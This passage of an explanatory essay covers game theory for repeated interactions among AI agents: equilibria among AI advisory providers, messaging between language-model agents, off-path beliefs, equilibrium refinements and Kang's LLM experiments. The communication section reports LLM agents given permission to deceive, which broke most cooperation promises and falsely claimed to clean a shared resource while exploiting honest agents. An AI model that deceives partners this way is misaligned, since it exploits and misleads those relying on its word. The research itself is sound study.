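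Their example is a heist with a planner, a burglar and a driver, each of whom must blame one of the other two. If the planner blames the burglar, the burglar blames the driver and the driver blames the planner, all three go free and get 0. If two of them blame the third, that one loses 2.1 and the others each gain 1. Three providers advise the clients in these roles. Each advises 80% of the clients in a different role and 10% of those in each of the other two. Suppose the providers have settled on the circle of blame, and one day 1% of burglars blame the planner instead. Someone has deviated, but it could be any of the three providers, because each advises at least 10% of burglars.

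Shaki and colleagues prove that sufficiently patient providers can still support, as closely as desired, any feasible payoffs that give each provider strictly more than its minmax payoff. The result is an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no provider can gain more than a small amount ε by changing its strategy. This kind of equilibrium does not guarantee that providers would want to carry out the punishments.

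The proof identifies the culprit by inspecting the providers one at a time:

1. The provider under inspection occasionally makes a test move at secret, random times, telling all its clients in a role to make the same move.
2. If the population's behaviour ever shifts by more than this provider could have caused alone, someone else must be deviating. The others clear it and inspect the next provider.
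3. If the shifts are small enough for it to have caused but happen much more often than the tests should, the others punish it for a fixed number of rounds.

In the heist, suppose the drivers' provider is under inspection and tells all its burglars, 10% of the total, to blame the planner. If the burglars' provider moves another 1% in the same round, the total is 11%, which clears the drivers' provider. A provider that deviates often can't avoid such coincidences because it doesn't know when the tests will happen. A provider that deviates rarely may go unpunished, which is one reason the equilibrium is only approximate.

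The theorem concerns what providers could do, and Shaki and colleagues state that it isn't a claim about current systems. It also leaves out clients who ignore advice or switch providers.

### Letting the agents talk

Messages can restore some of the common knowledge that players lose when their signals are private, because both sides know what was said. Sugaya notes that the difficulty is getting players to tell the truth when nobody has firm evidence against a liar.

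Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, tested messages between language-model agents that sometimes make mistakes. All the agents were copies of Gemma-3-12B, a small model from Google. They played 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The experimenters flipped each chosen move with a probability of 10% and warned the agents in the prompt that unintended moves could happen. Some agents had instructions to be benevolent, some had permission to deceive, and "neutral" agents had neither. Each pairing played 15 games without messages and 15 in which each agent could send one sentence per round, which its partner read before its next move.

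After mutual defection, neutral agents returned to cooperation with probability 0.09 without messages and 0.22 with them, and the 95% confidence intervals (0.05 to 0.14 and 0.18 to 0.27) do not overlap. If these probabilities stayed constant across rounds, an agent would take about 11 rounds to return to cooperation without messages and between four and five with them. Deceptive agents played much like constant defectors with or without messages, and broke 84% of their promises to cooperate.

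Tirapongprasert and colleagues conclude that honest messages let a partner tell a mistake from exploitation. That is plausible, but messages can also help more simply, by proposing a fresh start. In the game they describe in detail, the agent that repaired the relationship announced that it was defecting that round, without calling it an accident, and that it hoped both would cooperate afterwards.

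Messages did more harm in a second game, in which four agents shared a resource that some of them had to keep clean. With one deceiver among three benevolent agents, allowing messages raised the deceiver's earnings from 3.76 to 7.13 per round and lowered the benevolent agents' earnings from 2.14 to 1.38. The deceiver often claimed to be cleaning when it wasn't. An agent that recognized the lie still could not punish only the deceiver, because stopping its own cleaning would have hurt the whole group.

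## What should an agent believe after a move it did not expect?

Suppose two agents have cooperated for twenty rounds of the running prisoner's dilemma, and then one of them defects. The other agent considers two explanations. Its partner may have slipped and will keep cooperating as long as the agent does, or its partner may have switched to defecting for good. At δ = 0.8, cooperating in the next round is worth 10 after a slip and 4 after a switch, since after a switch the agent would earn 0 in that round and then defect from then on. Defecting is worth 7 after a slip and 5 after a switch. The agent should therefore forgive if it thinks a slip is at least 25% likely, and punish otherwise.

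If the agent knows how often slips and switches happen, it can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, to calculate the probability that a defection was a slip. The rule divides the probability of a slip by the total probability of seeing a defection. If slips and switches each happen in 1% of rounds, the result is 1/2 and the agent should forgive. If switches still happen in 1% of rounds but slips in only 0.1%, the result is 1/11, or about 9%, and the agent should punish. Only the ratio of slips to switches matters, so both could be a million times rarer without changing either result. But if the agent's model of its partner gives both a probability of zero, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

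Equilibrium theory runs into this constantly. An equilibrium specifies what everyone does, so every deviation from it has a probability of zero, and yet the threats that hold it together are plans for what to do after a deviation. (The earlier example with private signals avoided this problem, because a misreading could always explain an unexpected defection.)

### When the explanation matters

If agents see every move and know each other's payoffs, subgame perfection is enough. An agent that sees a deviation then knows where it is in the game, and it assumes that everyone will follow their strategies from there. For example, a grim-trigger player doesn't need to know why its partner defected.

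Beliefs matter when something relevant is hidden, such as a past move, a private signal or a player's "type". A player's type is whatever it privately knows about itself, such as its payoffs. The agent at the start of this section saw the defection but didn't know what type of partner it now had. Hidden types also help explain reputations. In the standard analysis of a game between a chain store and its possible competitors, the store had no reason to build a reputation for toughness, so Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, added a little uncertainty about payoffs.

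Subgame perfection is often useless in such games. A subgame has to start at a point where everyone knows what has happened so far. If players don't know each other's types, the only subgame may be the whole game, as Manea (2010) points out in the MIT lecture notes *14.126 Game Theory*. Subgame perfection then requires nothing beyond Nash equilibrium, so an equilibrium can still rely on threats that no sensible player would carry out.

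### The same deviation, three beliefs

*Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (Milchtaich, 2023) isolates the problem in a small game. Player 1 chooses Out, L or R. If player 1 chooses Out, the game ends. Otherwise player 2 replies with l or r, knowing only that player 1 did not choose Out. The paper leaves player 1's payoff from Out open, and we set it to 1 here.

| Player 1's move | Payoffs if player 2 replies l | Payoffs if player 2 replies r |
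|---|---|---|
| Out | 1, 2 (no reply) | 1, 2 (no reply) |
| L | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| R | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |

Player 2 would like player 1 to stay out and can punish it for not doing so by playing r, which leaves player 1 with 0 instead of the 1 it would get by staying out. Playing l would reward the deviation with 2. But player 2 does better with l if player 1 chose L and with r if player 1 chose R. If player 2 believes that player 1 chose L with probability p, its expected payoff is p from l and 1 − p from r, so it is willing to punish only if p is at most 1/2.

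If player 1 always chooses Out, Bayes' rule gives no value for p. One way to get a value is to suppose that player 1 intends to choose Out but occasionally makes a mistake, and then to let the mistakes become rarer. Suppose player 1 chooses L by mistake with small probability ε and R with the much smaller probability ε². Then p = ε/(ε + ε²) = 1/(1 + ε), which approaches 1 as ε approaches 0.

| Probability of L | Probability of R | Belief in L at ε = 0.01 | Belief in the limit | Player 2's best reply |
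|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | ε² | 0.99 | 1 | l, so the threat fails |
| ε² | ε | 0.01 | 0 | r, so the threat works |
| ε | ε | 0.50 | 1/2 | Either |

Other ratios give other beliefs. For example, if L is three times as likely as R, p is 3/4. In every row of the table, player 1 chooses Out at least 98% of the time when ε = 0.01. As ε shrinks further, player 1's behaviour becomes the same in every row, but the beliefs continue to differ by as much as before.

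### Equilibria that allow for mistakes

Reinhard Selten introduced mistakes of this kind in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975). In his concept of trembling-hand perfection, every player makes every available move with at least some tiny probability, so Bayes' rule always applies. A set of strategies is trembling-hand perfect if, for some sequence of mistake probabilities shrinking to zero, each player's strategy remains a best response to the others' slightly unreliable play.

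This removes equilibria that hold only if nobody ever makes a mistake. In one of Manea's examples, two players earn 1 each if both choose their first option and nothing otherwise. Both choosing the second option is a Nash equilibrium, since neither can gain by switching alone. But if there is any chance that the other player will pick the first option by accident, a player does better by switching to the first option.

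Selten also assumed that mistakes at different decision points are independent, so one slip doesn't make the same player more likely to slip again. Manea explains that without this assumption, a player's bad move could be justified by supposing that anyone who reaches that point is prone to errors. But in a long relationship, an agent that takes independence literally will treat its partner's tenth unexpected defection in a row as a tenth separate accident, when a bug or a change of policy would explain it far better.

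Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, made beliefs an explicit part of the solution. A sequential equilibrium consists of a strategy for each player and a belief at every decision point about how the game got there. It has to meet two conditions:

- Sequential rationality: at every decision point, on-path or off-path, each player's strategy is the best available for the rest of the game, given its beliefs and the others' strategies.
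- Consistency: the beliefs are the limit of those that Bayes' rule gives for some sequence of mistakes shrinking to zero.

In a sequential equilibrium, mistakes only explain what has already happened, and players don't have to guard against future ones. Both players choosing the second option in Manea's example is therefore a sequential equilibrium, but not a trembling-hand perfect one. Every trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is sequential, and the two concepts agree for almost all payoffs. Every finite game has at least one of each. *On the Equivalence Between Subgame Perfection and Sequentiality* identifies the largest set of finite game forms in which sequential equilibrium selects the same strategies as subgame perfection.

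Suppose player 2 had a third reply that gave both players −1 whatever player 1 chose. The threat of this reply would keep player 1 out, and subgame perfection would allow it because player 2's decision doesn't begin a subgame. Sequential rationality would rule it out, because no belief could justify it when l and r each give player 2 at least 0. But sequential rationality still allows the threat to play r, since player 2 can believe that R is the more likely mistake.

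Consistency also requires players who see the same deviation to explain it in the same way. Manea reports the objection that different players have no reason to share a theory about something that was never going to happen. The usual answer is that equilibrium analysis already assumes players agree about each other's strategies. That answer seems weaker for agents that learned separately. Self-confirming equilibrium, a concept better suited to learning, does not require shared explanations.

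A more technical difficulty is that a consistent belief need not correspond to any single conjecture about the strategies the other players had been using. Kreps and Wilson claimed that it always does, but Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, gave a counterexample. Players 1 and 3 can each quit or proceed, and player 2 moves between them. Chance decides which of the two goes first, and none of the players knows the order. In equilibrium both quit, so player 2 never gets to move. If it does get to move, its strategy makes sense only if it assigns a probability of at least 1/3 to each of the two having gone first and proceeded. So player 2 has to suppose that both of them sometimes proceed. But it must also assume that the one still to move will certainly quit, which contradicts that supposition.

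### Simpler rules for beliefs

Perfect Bayesian equilibrium replaces the sequences of mistakes with direct rules. Strategies must be sequentially rational, and beliefs must follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. In the loosest versions, a player may believe anything after a zero-probability event. The idea is older than sequential equilibrium, but *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and sequential equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1991) defined it precisely for games in which players have hidden types and see each other's moves.

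Theorists usually add a few restrictions on off-path beliefs. Suppose sellers A, B and C each know only their own costs, and A unexpectedly cuts its price. B and C may then change their minds about A's costs, but they have to reach the same conclusion. C can't change its mind about B's costs, because A knows nothing about those. B and C must also use Bayes' rule to interpret A's next moves as soon as their revised beliefs allow it.

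Consistency implies all of these restrictions. Authors differ over which ones belong in the definition of perfect Bayesian equilibrium, so Manea prefers sequential equilibrium. The choice makes no difference in the Out, L, R game, where player 2 can hold any belief under either concept.

How the game is written down can matter more, a criticism that Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens made in 1986. Suppose the payoffs change slightly, so that L pays player 1 half a point more than R, whatever player 2 replies. If player 1 picks from Out, L and R in a single step, player 2 can still believe that R is the likelier mistake, and the threat of r still keeps player 1 out. If player 1 instead first chooses whether to stay out and then chooses between L and R, player 1 will always choose L after entering. Player 2 should therefore reply l, so player 1 will enter and earn 2.5.

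Player 1 has the same options in both versions, so it is strange that the threat works in only one. Manea doubts that the versions are equivalent. If agents make mistakes at each decision, a player that enters by mistake in the two-step version can still choose L on purpose, while in the one-step version the mistake itself determines whether it plays L or R. Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978) avoids the discrepancy by assuming that mistakes are far rarer when they lower a player's payoff more, so player 2 believes player 1 chose L in both versions. This assumption doesn't help with the original payoffs, because there L and R lower player 1's payoff by the same amount.

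### What did the deviator stand to gain?

Consistency depends on the game's structure, not on what players want, so it allows some perverse interpretations of unexpected moves. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) studies two players who take turns choosing between a safe option that pays nothing and a risky one that costs something to try. The risky option sometimes pays off if it is good and never does if it is bad. Each player sees the other's choices but not the other's payoffs. A player whose attempt has paid off knows that the risky option is good and should choose it from then on, so a return to the safe option ought to mean that the player has had no success.

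Renault and colleagues nevertheless construct a sequential equilibrium in which a player who unexpectedly returns to the safe option convinces the other player that they have succeeded. The reasoning is the same as with L and R. If successful players return to the safe option by mistake far more often than unsuccessful ones do, then whoever returns to it unexpectedly has probably succeeded. Renault and colleagues exclude such beliefs by requiring players to treat the safe option as evidence of failure. The original game always has a sequential equilibrium in which nobody randomises, but with this requirement such an equilibrium sometimes doesn't exist.

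In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed a more general rule, the intuitive criterion, in 1987. It applies when a player with a hidden type moves first and another player responds. After an unexpected move, the responder rules out any type that could not earn more from that move than it earns in equilibrium. If some remaining type would then be sure to gain by making the move, the equilibrium fails the criterion.

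In their best-known example, player 1 is surly with probability 0.9 and wimpy with probability 0.1, and orders beer or quiche in front of a bully who wants to fight only the wimpy type. In Manea's version, player 1 gains 1 point from its favourite breakfast (beer if surly, quiche if wimpy) and loses 2 points if there is a fight. In one sequential equilibrium, both types order quiche because the bully would take beer as a sign of weakness and fight. The surly type earns 0 and would earn −1 by ordering beer.

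This equilibrium fails the intuitive criterion. The wimpy type already earns 1 and could earn at most 0 by ordering beer, so only the surly type could gain from ordering it. The bully should therefore leave beer drinkers alone, and the surly type will then order beer. The bully's threat works only if the bully ignores who would want to defy it. Another equilibrium, in which both types order beer and the bully fights anyone who orders quiche, satisfies the criterion because only the wimpy type could gain from ordering quiche.

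The criterion treats a deviation as a deliberate choice, which is reasonable for an agent that plans well and less so for one that malfunctions. Similar reasoning doesn't settle the belief in the Out, L, R game even if player 1 plans perfectly. Both L and R could earn it 2 points, so neither is the more sensible deviation.

### Refusing to pick a belief

Player 1 stays out in that game if player 2 holds any belief from 0 to 1/2, and enters if player 2 believes strongly enough in L. Milchtaich (2026) objects in the August 2026 version of *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* that nothing justifies choosing one of these beliefs over another. Equilibrium strategies have to be best responses, but off-path beliefs don't have to meet any such requirement. They are hardly a convention among the players either, since the situations they concern never arise.

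Milchtaich's alternative, agnostic sequential equilibrium, requires each prescribed move to be optimal under every consistent belief. In practice, one can check a move as follows:

1. Find the smallest sets of deviations that would explain how the game reached this point. A set is small enough if dropping any deviation from it would leave the situation unexplained.
2. Work out what the player should believe under each explanation, assuming that everyone otherwise followed their strategies.
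3. Accept the prescribed move only if it is best under every one of these beliefs.

Milchtaich proves that checking these explanations is enough, because every consistent belief is a weighted average of the beliefs they produce. A move that is best under each of those beliefs is therefore best under any average of them. The simplest explanations never imply that someone will deviate again later, so they avoid the contradiction that Kreps and Ramey found.

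If player 2 has to move in the Out, L, R game, the two simplest explanations are that player 1 chose L and that it chose R. The reply r is best only after R, so player 1 staying out because of the threat of r is not an agnostic equilibrium. Player 1 choosing L and player 2 replying l is an agnostic equilibrium. In it, player 2 expects player 1 to choose L, so it needs no arbitrary belief about why it has to move.

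The requirement is hard to meet when a player can't tell whom to blame. In one of Milchtaich's examples, a fifth player learns that two of four others deviated, but not which two. Each of the six possible pairs is a simplest explanation. Punishing a particular player would have to be the fifth player's best move even if that player was not one of the two who deviated. By contrast, the concept doesn't weaken grim trigger when all moves are visible and all payoffs are known, because only one history is possible.

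Sometimes no agnostic equilibrium exists. If Out gives player 1 a payoff above 2, player 1 will stay out whatever player 2 threatens, but neither l nor r is best under both explanations, so no full specification of both players' strategies qualifies. Milchtaich's solution, an agnostic sequential polyequilibrium, leaves some choices open by giving each player a set of strategies. It can exclude a strategy only if some strategy in that player's set does at least as well at every decision point, under all the beliefs and opposing strategies that remain possible. In this game, the solution has player 1 stay out and leaves player 2's reply open, which is enough to predict the outcome.

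A second example shows how much this can narrow the predictions. A dollar is in either a blue or a yellow box, with equal probability. Player 1 knows which box and offers to sell that information. Player 2 can pay and open the right box, or refuse and guess, which is worth 50 cents on average. Any price from 0 to 50 cents is possible in a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Suppose the equilibrium price is 20 cents. If player 1 asks for 30 cents instead, player 2 refuses and opens the blue box, convinced that an unexpected price means the dollar is there.

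It could just as well mean yellow, and then opening the blue box would earn nothing, tossing a coin would earn 50 cents, and paying would earn 70 cents. No form of refusal is at least as good as paying under both beliefs, so player 2 can't rule out paying 30 cents, and player 1 has no reason to settle for 20. The same argument rules out every outcome in which player 1 earns less than 50 cents. Above 50 cents, tossing a coin beats paying under either belief, so player 2 can safely refuse. So 50 cents is the only definite payoff for player 1 in an agnostic polyequilibrium.

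In *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons*, Durvasula and Roughgarden (2026) deal with arbitrary beliefs in another way. They keep sequential equilibrium, which requires the buyer to have a belief about quality even after prices the seller never asks, and look for guarantees that hold whatever those beliefs are. In one example, the seller knows whether an item's quality is 1 or 2, and the buyer's value per unit of quality is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Whatever the price, the worst the buyer can infer is that the quality is 1. The buyer will therefore accept a price of 0.5 at least half the time, so a seller with a low-quality item must earn at least as much in equilibrium as that price guarantees.

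The agnostic concept has drawbacks even where an equilibrium exists. If Out gives a payoff of exactly 2, player 1 choosing L and player 2 replying l is still an agnostic equilibrium, even though Out would be better if there were any chance of player 2 playing r by mistake. The concept also doesn't account for motives unless one adds them. Without them, neither of the breakfast equilibria is agnostic, because the bully can't rule out either type. Once the bully excludes types that could not gain from the unexpected move, as the intuitive criterion requires, the beer equilibrium qualifies. Restricting beliefs can only add agnostic equilibria, because each move then has to be optimal under fewer beliefs, whereas with other concepts it usually leaves fewer equilibria.

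The simplest explanation can also be the wrong one. Milchtaich considers a game in which player 1 chooses between Out and In, and after In both players choose again without seeing each other's choice. Player 1's strategy is to choose Out, and to choose R if it ever finds itself in. If player 1 does go in, the simplest explanation is a single mistake, so player 2 should expect R. But going in and then choosing R is worse for player 1 than staying out, whatever player 2 does. A player that went in on purpose must be planning something else. (Game theorists call this kind of reasoning forward induction.)

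An agent may also have evidence about its partner's mistakes, for example if the partner explores at a known rate. If player 1 accidentally chooses L in 4% of games and R in 1%, then after an unexpected move player 2 should assign probability 0.8 to L and reply l. Bayes' rule applies as usual here, so player 2 has no reason to be agnostic.

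## Which equilibrium can learning agents reach?

An agent that learns from experience corrects a belief when something happens that contradicts it. Once two agents settle into a pattern of play, their beliefs about that pattern become accurate, but their beliefs about what would happen if one of them deviated can stay wrong indefinitely. Levine and Fudenberg (1993) formalized this as a solution concept in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about situations that arise in play (on-path) but can be wrong about those that don't (off-path).

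Suppose two agents play the running prisoner's dilemma at δ = 0.8, and each always cooperates because it believes the other uses grim trigger. In fact neither would retaliate, so either could earn 15 instead of 10 by defecting forever. This is not a Nash equilibrium, but because both always cooperate, neither agent will ever see anything that contradicts its belief.

False beliefs can also sustain mutual defection. Suppose two agents defect in every round, each believing that the other will defect whatever happens, so neither tries cooperating. In fact, each would cooperate for good after seeing the other cooperate once. An agent that tried cooperating would lose one point in that round and then have a cooperative partner, so it would earn at least 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8 in total instead of 5.

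Sequential equilibrium requires agents to play best replies at every decision point and to share an explanation of every deviation. On-path experience alone cannot teach them this, so if agents that learned separately reach a sequential equilibrium, something must have given them off-path experience.

### How much will a patient agent test?

One possible source is deliberate experiment. Unlike an impatient learner, a patient one may try an action that doesn't look best now, because it can use what it learns for a long time. *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003) examines which false beliefs survive when rational, patient agents experiment as much as is worthwhile for them. Its model has large populations of long-lived agents who meet at random.

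The main example comes from the Code of Hammurabi. A person accused of a crime had to jump into the river. If he sank, the accuser took his house, and if he escaped unhurt, the accuser was put to death. The law makes sense only if the guilty are more likely to drown. A simpler superstition, that lightning strikes criminals, would deter crime just as well without judges, but it could not last because young people with long lives ahead of them would commit a few crimes to see what happened and learn that lightning did not strike them.

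The belief about the river can last because criminals do get punished, so people who try crime learn not to. Only an accuser could discover that the river is as likely to drown the innocent as the guilty, and only by making a false accusation. Because crimes are rare, accusers seldom get to act, so what they could learn isn't worth the risk of a false accusation.

In general, patient learners end up at outcomes that some Nash equilibrium also produces, but they can keep false beliefs about what would happen after two or more deviations. The paper's example has three players who move in turn. Each can either pass or stop the game, and a player who stops gets 1 while the others get 0. If all three pass, each gets 2. The third player would pass, so the second should pass too, and so should the first. But if the second player wrongly expects the third to stop, the second will stop, and the first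 is then right to stop immediately. The first player may occasionally pass as a test, but this only confirms that the second stops.

The proofs cover games in which each player moves at most once, which excludes repeated games. Still, the analogy suggests a weakness in the penal codes described earlier. Patient agents would learn whether their partners punish defections, but they might never learn whether anyone punishes a player who fails to punish a defection. Accidents would rarely show them. If each of two agents makes an unintended move in 1% of rounds, one of them defects by accident in about 2% of rounds, and the other accidentally fails to punish 1% of those defections. That happens about once in 5,000 rounds.

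### Exploration as a theory of mistakes

Q-learners explore at random, whether or not a test is worthwhile. Their exploration rule therefore determines what a partner should believe after an unexpected move, as hypothetical mistakes do in theorists' models.

In the Out, L, R game, suppose player 1 has learned to choose Out and explores by occasionally picking one of its three moves at random. It then chooses L and R equally often, so player 2 should assign probability 1/2 to L when it has to reply. Player 2's two replies are therefore equally good, however rarely player 1 explores. If player 2 is also a learner, chance differences between its estimates of the two replies will decide which one it settles on, and so whether player 1 faces the threat that keeps it out.

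Many learners instead choose each move with a probability proportional to exp(value/temperature), so they try bad moves less often. Suppose player 1 gets one point less from R than from L, whatever player 2 replies. At a temperature of 0.5, player 1 chooses L about 7.4 times as often as R (exp(1/0.5) ≈ 7.4), so the probability of L after an unexpected move is 7.4/8.4, or about 0.88. Player 2 then gets 0.88 on average from l and 0.12 from r, so it should learn to play l. The threat then disappears, and player 1 will start choosing L once it notices.

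Theorists call an equilibrium with errors of this kind a quantal response equilibrium. *Causal Mirage Equilibrium in Agentic Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes it as a version of Nash equilibrium in which players err according to a logit rule, like the one above, or another probabilistic rule. A learner, however, applies the rule to its current estimates, which may be wrong. If a few unlucky rounds left player 1's estimate for L one point below its estimate for R, player 1 would choose L with probability 0.12 after an unexpected move, and player 2 would learn to carry out the threat.

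Designers usually reduce exploration over time, and the two rules then lead to different beliefs. The probability of L stays at 1/2 with uniform exploration, but with the exponential rule it rises to 0.98 at a temperature of 0.25 and to more than 0.9999 at 0.1. Sequential equilibrium allows many beliefs, and the exploration rule determines which one arises.

That conclusion assumes player 2 gets enough experience to learn the right reply. Suppose player 1 explores uniformly with probability 1/t in game t. Over a million games it makes only about 14 random choices, and about ten of those are L or R. With probability 1/t², player 2 can expect to move about once, even if the games go on forever. Its reply off-path will then depend on its starting values and a little luck, and player 1 may have the wrong idea of what that reply is. So if exploration fades too quickly, the agents are back in a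 self-confirming equilibrium. (Things can be worse for agents that use neural networks instead of tables. Training on ordinary rounds can change how such an agent would respond to a deviation, without any deviation occurring to correct it.)

### Learners that update by Bayes' rule

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each strategy its partner might be using. It updates these probabilities after every round and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff over current and future rounds.

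Suppose the prior is 60% grim trigger, 20% always cooperate and 20% always defect. At δ = 0.8, the agent expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 from cooperating first and 0.6 × 7 + 0.2 × 15 + 0.2 × 5 = 8.2 from defecting, so it cooperates. If the partner also cooperates, the agent rules out always defect and raises its probability of grim trigger to 75%. It now expects 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 15 = 9 from defecting, less than the 10 from cooperating, so it goes on cooperating and its probabilities never change again. If the partner's strategy is in fact always cooperate, the agent will predict every move correctly but never learn that defecting would have earned it 15.

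Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993) that Bayesian learners in a repeated game eventually play almost as if they were in a Nash equilibrium. Their main condition is a "grain of truth", meaning that each agent's prior gives some positive probability to what the others are actually doing. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, set out the argument, which has three steps:

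1. With a grain of truth, an agent's predictions of future play converge to the truth along the path that actually occurs.
2. From some round on, each agent is therefore best responding to beliefs that are nearly correct on-path. This is close to a self-confirming equilibrium.
3. For every such outcome, there is a Nash equilibrium with the same or almost the same path of play.

The third step can seem surprising, since the two deluded cooperators above were not in a Nash equilibrium. But if each really used grim trigger, as the other believes, they would be in one, and they would make the same moves as they do now. The theorem is about those moves and doesn't imply that either agent would carry out the punishment the other expects.

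Even this result depends on agents seeing all moves and knowing their own payoffs. Meulemans and colleagues explain that an agent that has to learn its payoffs may believe any change in its behaviour would be disastrous, and so never try one. The resulting play need not match any Nash equilibrium.

### Can the prior contain the truth?

A grain of truth is hard to guarantee when the partner is learning too. The partner's real strategy is then "update my beliefs and best respond", which may not be among the strategies the agent considers. Adding it to the agent's list changes the agent's beliefs and so its best response, which may now be missing from the partner's list. Adding that response to the partner's list changes the partner's best response, and so on. The agents need a list that already contains the best responses to beliefs over the strategies on it. Meulemans and colleagues credit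 Leike and colleagues with constructing a very large list of this kind in 2016, for idealised agents.

Kang's *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) summarises a result from John Nachbar's *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997): agents cannot in general keep a grain of truth and also best respond perfectly after every possible history. The strategies they can learn to predict often don't overlap with the optimal ones.

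Thomas Norman's *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (2022) avoids the contradiction by requiring agents to predict and respond well only along the path that their own choices produce. This weaker requirement still fails in one class of games, which Norman calls MM*. A game is in MM* if every player would get less than its minmax payoff by announcing a definite move and letting the others respond in their own interest. Rock-paper-scissors is in the class because anyone who announces a move loses. The prisoner's dilemma is not, because a player that announces defection gets its minmax payoff of 1.

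Norman's restriction makes the positive result possible, but it gives up the part of the strategy that contains the threats.

### Agents that sample a hypothesis

Kalai, Lehrer and Norman all assume that agents compute a best response to their full beliefs about an opponent. Language models produce their answers by random sampling, so Kang instead studies agents that draw one hypothesis about the opponent at random, according to the probabilities they currently assign, and play a best response as if that hypothesis were certain.

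The Bayesian in the earlier example, who assigns 75% probability to grim trigger and 25% to constant cooperation, always cooperates. An agent that instead samples a new hypothesis from these beliefs each round will defect with 25% probability until it learns more from its partner's reaction. These defections give it the off-path experience that the Bayesian lacks. It will soon learn that an unconditional cooperator won't punish it, but against a grim-trigger player it will destroy cooperation after about four rounds on average.

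Kang limits how much an agent can lose by sampling. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the hypotheses, then

loss ≤ 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

The loss is an average per round, with payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is the probability that two independent draws from the agent's beliefs would give different hypotheses. The intuition is to treat the opponent's strategy as one of those draws. If the agent's own draw matches it, the agent plays the best possible response, and if not, it loses at most 1. With beliefs of 75% and 25%, the limit is 0.375, and with 99% and 1%, it is 0.02. The actual loss can be well below the limit. If the agent in the example draws once and keeps the result, it expects 9.75 points instead of 10, a loss of less than 0.02 on Kang's scale.

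For the loss to vanish, the agent has to become certain of one hypothesis. Kang guarantees this with three assumptions:

- The agent chooses from a finite menu of hypotheses that includes the opponent's true strategy.
- Every strategy on the menu gives every move at least some minimum probability after every history.
- Each false hypothesis keeps making detectably different predictions from the true one along the realised path.

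The theorem also requires that the stage game not be in Norman's MM* class. Then, with probability 1, after some round, future play is always close to that of some approximate Nash equilibrium of the remaining game. Both the approximation and the closeness can be as tight as desired, but the theorem doesn't determine how long this takes or which equilibrium the agents reach. Kang's measure of closeness also gives the most weight to the near future. Differences that appear only more than ten rounds ahead contribute less than 0.1% to the measure, although at δ = 0.8 those later rounds carry 11% of the value.

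The assumptions conflict when every agent follows the rule. An agent certain of its opponent's strategy will usually play one best move and give the others almost no probability. But the opponent's menu must include this behaviour, and every strategy on that menu gives each move at least a minimum probability. Kang suggests adding small random mistakes to meet this minimum. The agents would then no longer play exact best responses, so the guarantee would presumably hold only up to a margin that depends on the mistakes.

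The guarantee is only that some Nash equilibrium produces play similar to the agents' actual play. Kang notes that agents may continue to disagree about histories they never reach, so they might be cooperating because of threats that nobody would carry out. The assumption of distinguishable hypotheses would rule this out if it held, because an agent that identifies its opponent's whole strategy also knows how that opponent responds to defection. But if the menu of hypotheses includes both grim trigger and constant cooperation, the assumption fails unless somebody defects, because the two make identical predictions while both players cooperate. If the menu includes only one of them, the agent's belief about punishment is set by whoever wrote the menu.

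### Kang's simulations

Kang tested three ways of using Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small open language model. In the first, the model chose a move directly. In the second, it predicted the opponent's next move and then responded to it. In the third, the model inferred the opponent's strategy by picking one from a menu, and ordinary code did the planning by simulating the agent's own possible strategies against that choice and playing the best one.

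Two copies using the same method played each of five games 20 times, for 200 rounds each time. Kang scored rounds 161 to 180. In one experiment, any move that fit either a one-round Nash equilibrium or the cooperative equilibrium counted as a success, so mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma counted too. Predicting first scored 100% in all five games, sampling and planning scored between 87.8% and 100%, and choosing directly scored between 0% and 64.5%.

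In a harder experiment, the prompt named a particular cooperative equilibrium and told each agent to strongly expect its opponent to play it. The table gives the percentage of late rounds in which play followed that equilibrium. In the last column, agents also had to learn their payoffs from private, noisy observations. A single comparison between two close payoffs was misleading about a quarter of the time.

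| Game and cooperative pattern | Choose directly | Predict first | Sample and plan | Sample and plan, noisy payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes: players with different favourites coordinate | 0 | 0 | 92.5 | 98.0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate under grim trigger | 0 | 100 | 98.0 | 71.2 |
| Promotions: two sellers take turns to discount | 0 | 0 | 94.8 | 71.0 |
| Samaritan: one player helps and the other works | 0 | 0 | 93.3 | 81.0 |
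| Lemons: a seller offers good quality and a buyer buys | 0 | 0 | 93.5 | 73.8 |

Planning helps agents follow a pattern that depends on future rounds. When payoffs were noisy, agents that predicted first scored 0% in every game, including the prisoner's dilemma.

The 100% result for predicting first in the original prisoner's dilemma is odd, because defecting is the best one-round response to any prediction in this version. It earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −5 against a defector. Kang's explanation, that cooperation is consistent with one-round best responses if the agents are optimistic about each other, therefore doesn't work here. The model was probably following the pattern in the prompt or taking later rounds into account on its own.

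These scores are little evidence of whether the agents would punish a defection. Two agents that cooperate from round 161 to round 180 look the same whether or not they would retaliate, and Kang did not force any agent to defect to test this. The prompt also specified which equilibrium each agent should expect, which independently built agents would have to work out themselves.

### Learners with partial models

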